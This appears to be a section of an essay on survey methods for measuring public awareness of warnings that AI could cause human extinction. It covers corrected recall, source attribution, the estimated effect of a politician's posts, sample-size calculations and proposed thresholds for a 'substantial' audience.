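People are bad at reporting where they heard a message. Pettigrew, Jongenelis and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Audience Members' Ability to Identify the Media Source*, tested this with an anti-smoking campaign in Western Australia. They ran the advertisements on television, in online videos and as web banners, in combinations that changed from week to week, and interviewed 719 people in the weeks between. In periods when the campaign used television, 91 percent of those who knew of it said they had seen it there. In periods without television, 90 percent said the same. Some may have remembered an earlier wave, but a pollster who trusted these answers would have credited television even when the campaign wasn't using it.

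People are even less likely to know who paid for a video. A viewer may remember seeing the warning on YouTube but not know whether the channel depends on grants or whether ControlAI sponsored that episode. The survey should ask for the name of the program, person or channel, and researchers should then sort the answers into own, funded, paid and independent channels. They should also ask where people heard about the invented event. If 30 percent of the sample say they heard the real story on television and 8 percent say the same of the invented one, the corrected figure for television is (0.30 − 0.08) ÷ 0.92, or 24 percent.

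Many people will name several sources, so the totals for the four kinds of channel will add up to more than the number of people who heard the warning. In the example below, 33 of every 100 adults heard it, four of them through more than one kind of channel.

| Channel (invented figures) | Named it, per 100 adults | Named only this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30 | 26 |
| Paid placement | 4 | 2 |
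| Funded | 3 | 1 |
| Own | 1 | 0 |

The last column is a better guide to the effect of campaigners' money. Three of the 33 would have missed the warning without the channels that campaigners own, fund or pay for. Counting from the first column would attribute up to eight to those channels. The lower figure leaves out some of campaigners' influence, because a publicist may have helped to arrange an interview on an independent channel.

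### What a politician adds

Bernie Sanders's followers may worry about AI because he does, or he may attract people who were worried already. To separate the two, a pollster would interview the same followers before and after he posts about extinction, and do the same with people of similar age, party and news habits who don't follow him:

Effect = (followers after − followers before) − (non-followers after − non-followers before)

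Suppose the share who have heard the warning rises from 30 to 42 percent among followers and from 28 to 36 percent among similar non-followers. The followers gained 12 points, but 8 of those probably came from news that everyone could see. The post's estimated effect is the remaining 4 points.

Comparing Sanders's followers with non-followers assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without his post. If followers of politicians react more strongly to any political news, the comparison overstates the post's effect. Two rounds of interviews before the post would show whether the groups were already moving apart. The comparison can also understate the effect, since a follower who tells a neighbour about the post raises the figure for non-followers.

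Finding enough followers to interview is difficult. If 5 percent of adults follow Sanders, a sample of 1,320 like Annenberg's would include about 66 of them, which is far too few. The pollster would have to screen 20,000 people to find 1,000 followers, or get help from a platform. The interviews also have to start before the post, which is possible only when a politician announces something in advance, as Sanders did with his September session with Hinton.

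Sanders's office could run a cleaner test itself by emailing a video about extinction to a randomly chosen half of its mailing list and surveying both halves a week later. The difference between the halves would measure the effect of sending the video. That result would apply to people on the mailing list, who are probably keener supporters than his followers on X.

### How many people to interview

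The Existential Risk Observatory's samples of 300 are big enough to detect only large changes. The number of people needed in each survey, or wave, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the earlier and later shares. The 1.96 keeps the risk of mistaking chance for a real change at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent probability, or power, of detecting a change that is real. For a rise from 24 to 29 percent, the formula gives:

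n = 7.85 × (0.1824 + 0.2059) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,220

With 300 people per wave, a survey would detect that rise only about 28 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 24 percent, the increase would have to be about 10 points, roughly what the Observatory found in summer 2026. Its surveys could easily have missed a change half that size.

Weighting raises the number of respondents needed. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67, so its 1,320 respondents give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 790. With the same design effect, detecting the 5-point rise would take about 2,040 respondents per wave.

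Interviewing the same people twice reduces the required sample again, because each person serves as their own comparison. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.5, the formula gives a sample of about 610 people, or 1,020 after allowing for weighting. In Annenberg's panel, the correlations for four questions about AI ranged from 0.55 to 0.66. Answers to an open question might be less stable, but a panel of 1,020 would probably be large enough.

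People who have answered questions about AI and extinction may be more likely to name AI in later interviews. Each interview should begin with the open-ended question, and each wave should include some new people. If the new people name AI much less often than the returning ones, the survey has caused part of the rise in mentions of AI.

A further wave three months after a burst of news would show how much of the attention lasted:

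Share of the rise that lasted = (later figure − starting figure) ÷ (peak − starting figure)

If unprompted awareness rises from 24 to 34 percent and then falls to 30 percent, 60 percent of the rise has lasted. Three months is long enough to test fairly whether a rise lasts. Pettigrew and colleagues left only a week between their advertising periods, partly because calls to a smoking helpline had previously returned to normal about a week after advertising stopped. Detecting a fall from 34 to 30 percent would take about 2,130 people per wave, before allowing for weighting, so a survey large enough to detect the rise could be too small to detect the decline.

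More AI news during the three months could hide the fading, so the pollster could keep asking about one dated event, such as Coxon's resignation, alongside the general question.

### What would count as substantial

Any threshold is partly arbitrary, but choosing one before the survey stops campaigners and sceptics from adjusting it to suit the result. The first two measurements below would show whether the audience is substantial, and the others would show how it came about and whether it lasted.

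| Measure | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Corrected recall of the extinction warning among non-specialists | At least 25% |
| Unprompted awareness of AI as a cause of extinction | At least half the figure for climate change in the same survey |
| Source | At least half of those who heard it did so through independent channels |
| Lasting attention | At least half of the rise remains after three months |

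A quarter of American adults is about 67 million people. If the people who had heard the warning were spread evenly through the population, someone with five close friends would have about a 76 percent chance of knowing at least one of them. News about the pandemic suggests an upper limit for what to expect. In May 2020, when COVID-19 dominated the news, an average of 58 percent of the adults surveyed by Kreps and Kriner recalled real headlines about the virus's origins and the government's response. Correcting for false recall would leave roughly 43 percent. It would be unreasonable to expect a larger share to recall a warning about AI, and 25 percent is still far more than enthusiasts could account for. Programmers and regular viewers of AI channels can't push the figure over the threshold, because it counts only non-specialists.

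Climate change is a good comparison for the second threshold because it has had decades of campaigns, news coverage and school lessons. Requiring AI to match it would be too strict, so the threshold is half the figure for climate change. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 British survey, climate change got 58 percent and AI got 9 percent, well short of the 29 percent needed. The Observatory's 2026 figure of 34 percent for Americans would pass against the British climate figure, but it comes from another country and a later year. A proper test would ask the same people about both and let them name as many causes as they like, so that AI and climate change don't compete for a place.

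Someone who thinks a substantial audience means half the public would be right to reject these thresholds, but could still use the survey to see how much more of the public the warning would have to reach.

Researchers could measure much of this audience without help from technology companies. One survey of about 2,000 randomly chosen adults, repeated three months later, could measure unprompted awareness, earlier familiarity, corrected recall and sources. Creators could publish their unique viewer counts and the other videos their audiences watch. ControlAI and 80,000 Hours could report how many visitors came to their websites from each video, as *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* suggested. Only X knows how many different people saw Coxon's posts, and YouTube would have to supply the exact audience overlap between channels.

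Researchers could then check the methods against one another. Allcott and Gentzkow estimated exposure to fake news from Facebook shares, website traffic and corrected recall, and their estimates ranged from less than one to about three stories per adult. If X reported that 10 million Americans had seen Coxon's posts and a survey found that 60 million remembered his warning, television and conversation would probably explain the difference.

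Pollsters can no longer collect a baseline for Sanders's followers from before Coxon resigned. The Observatory's summer survey offers a rough baseline for the autumn of 2026, but to have a good one for the next burst of attention, pollsters need to collect it while there is little news coverage.
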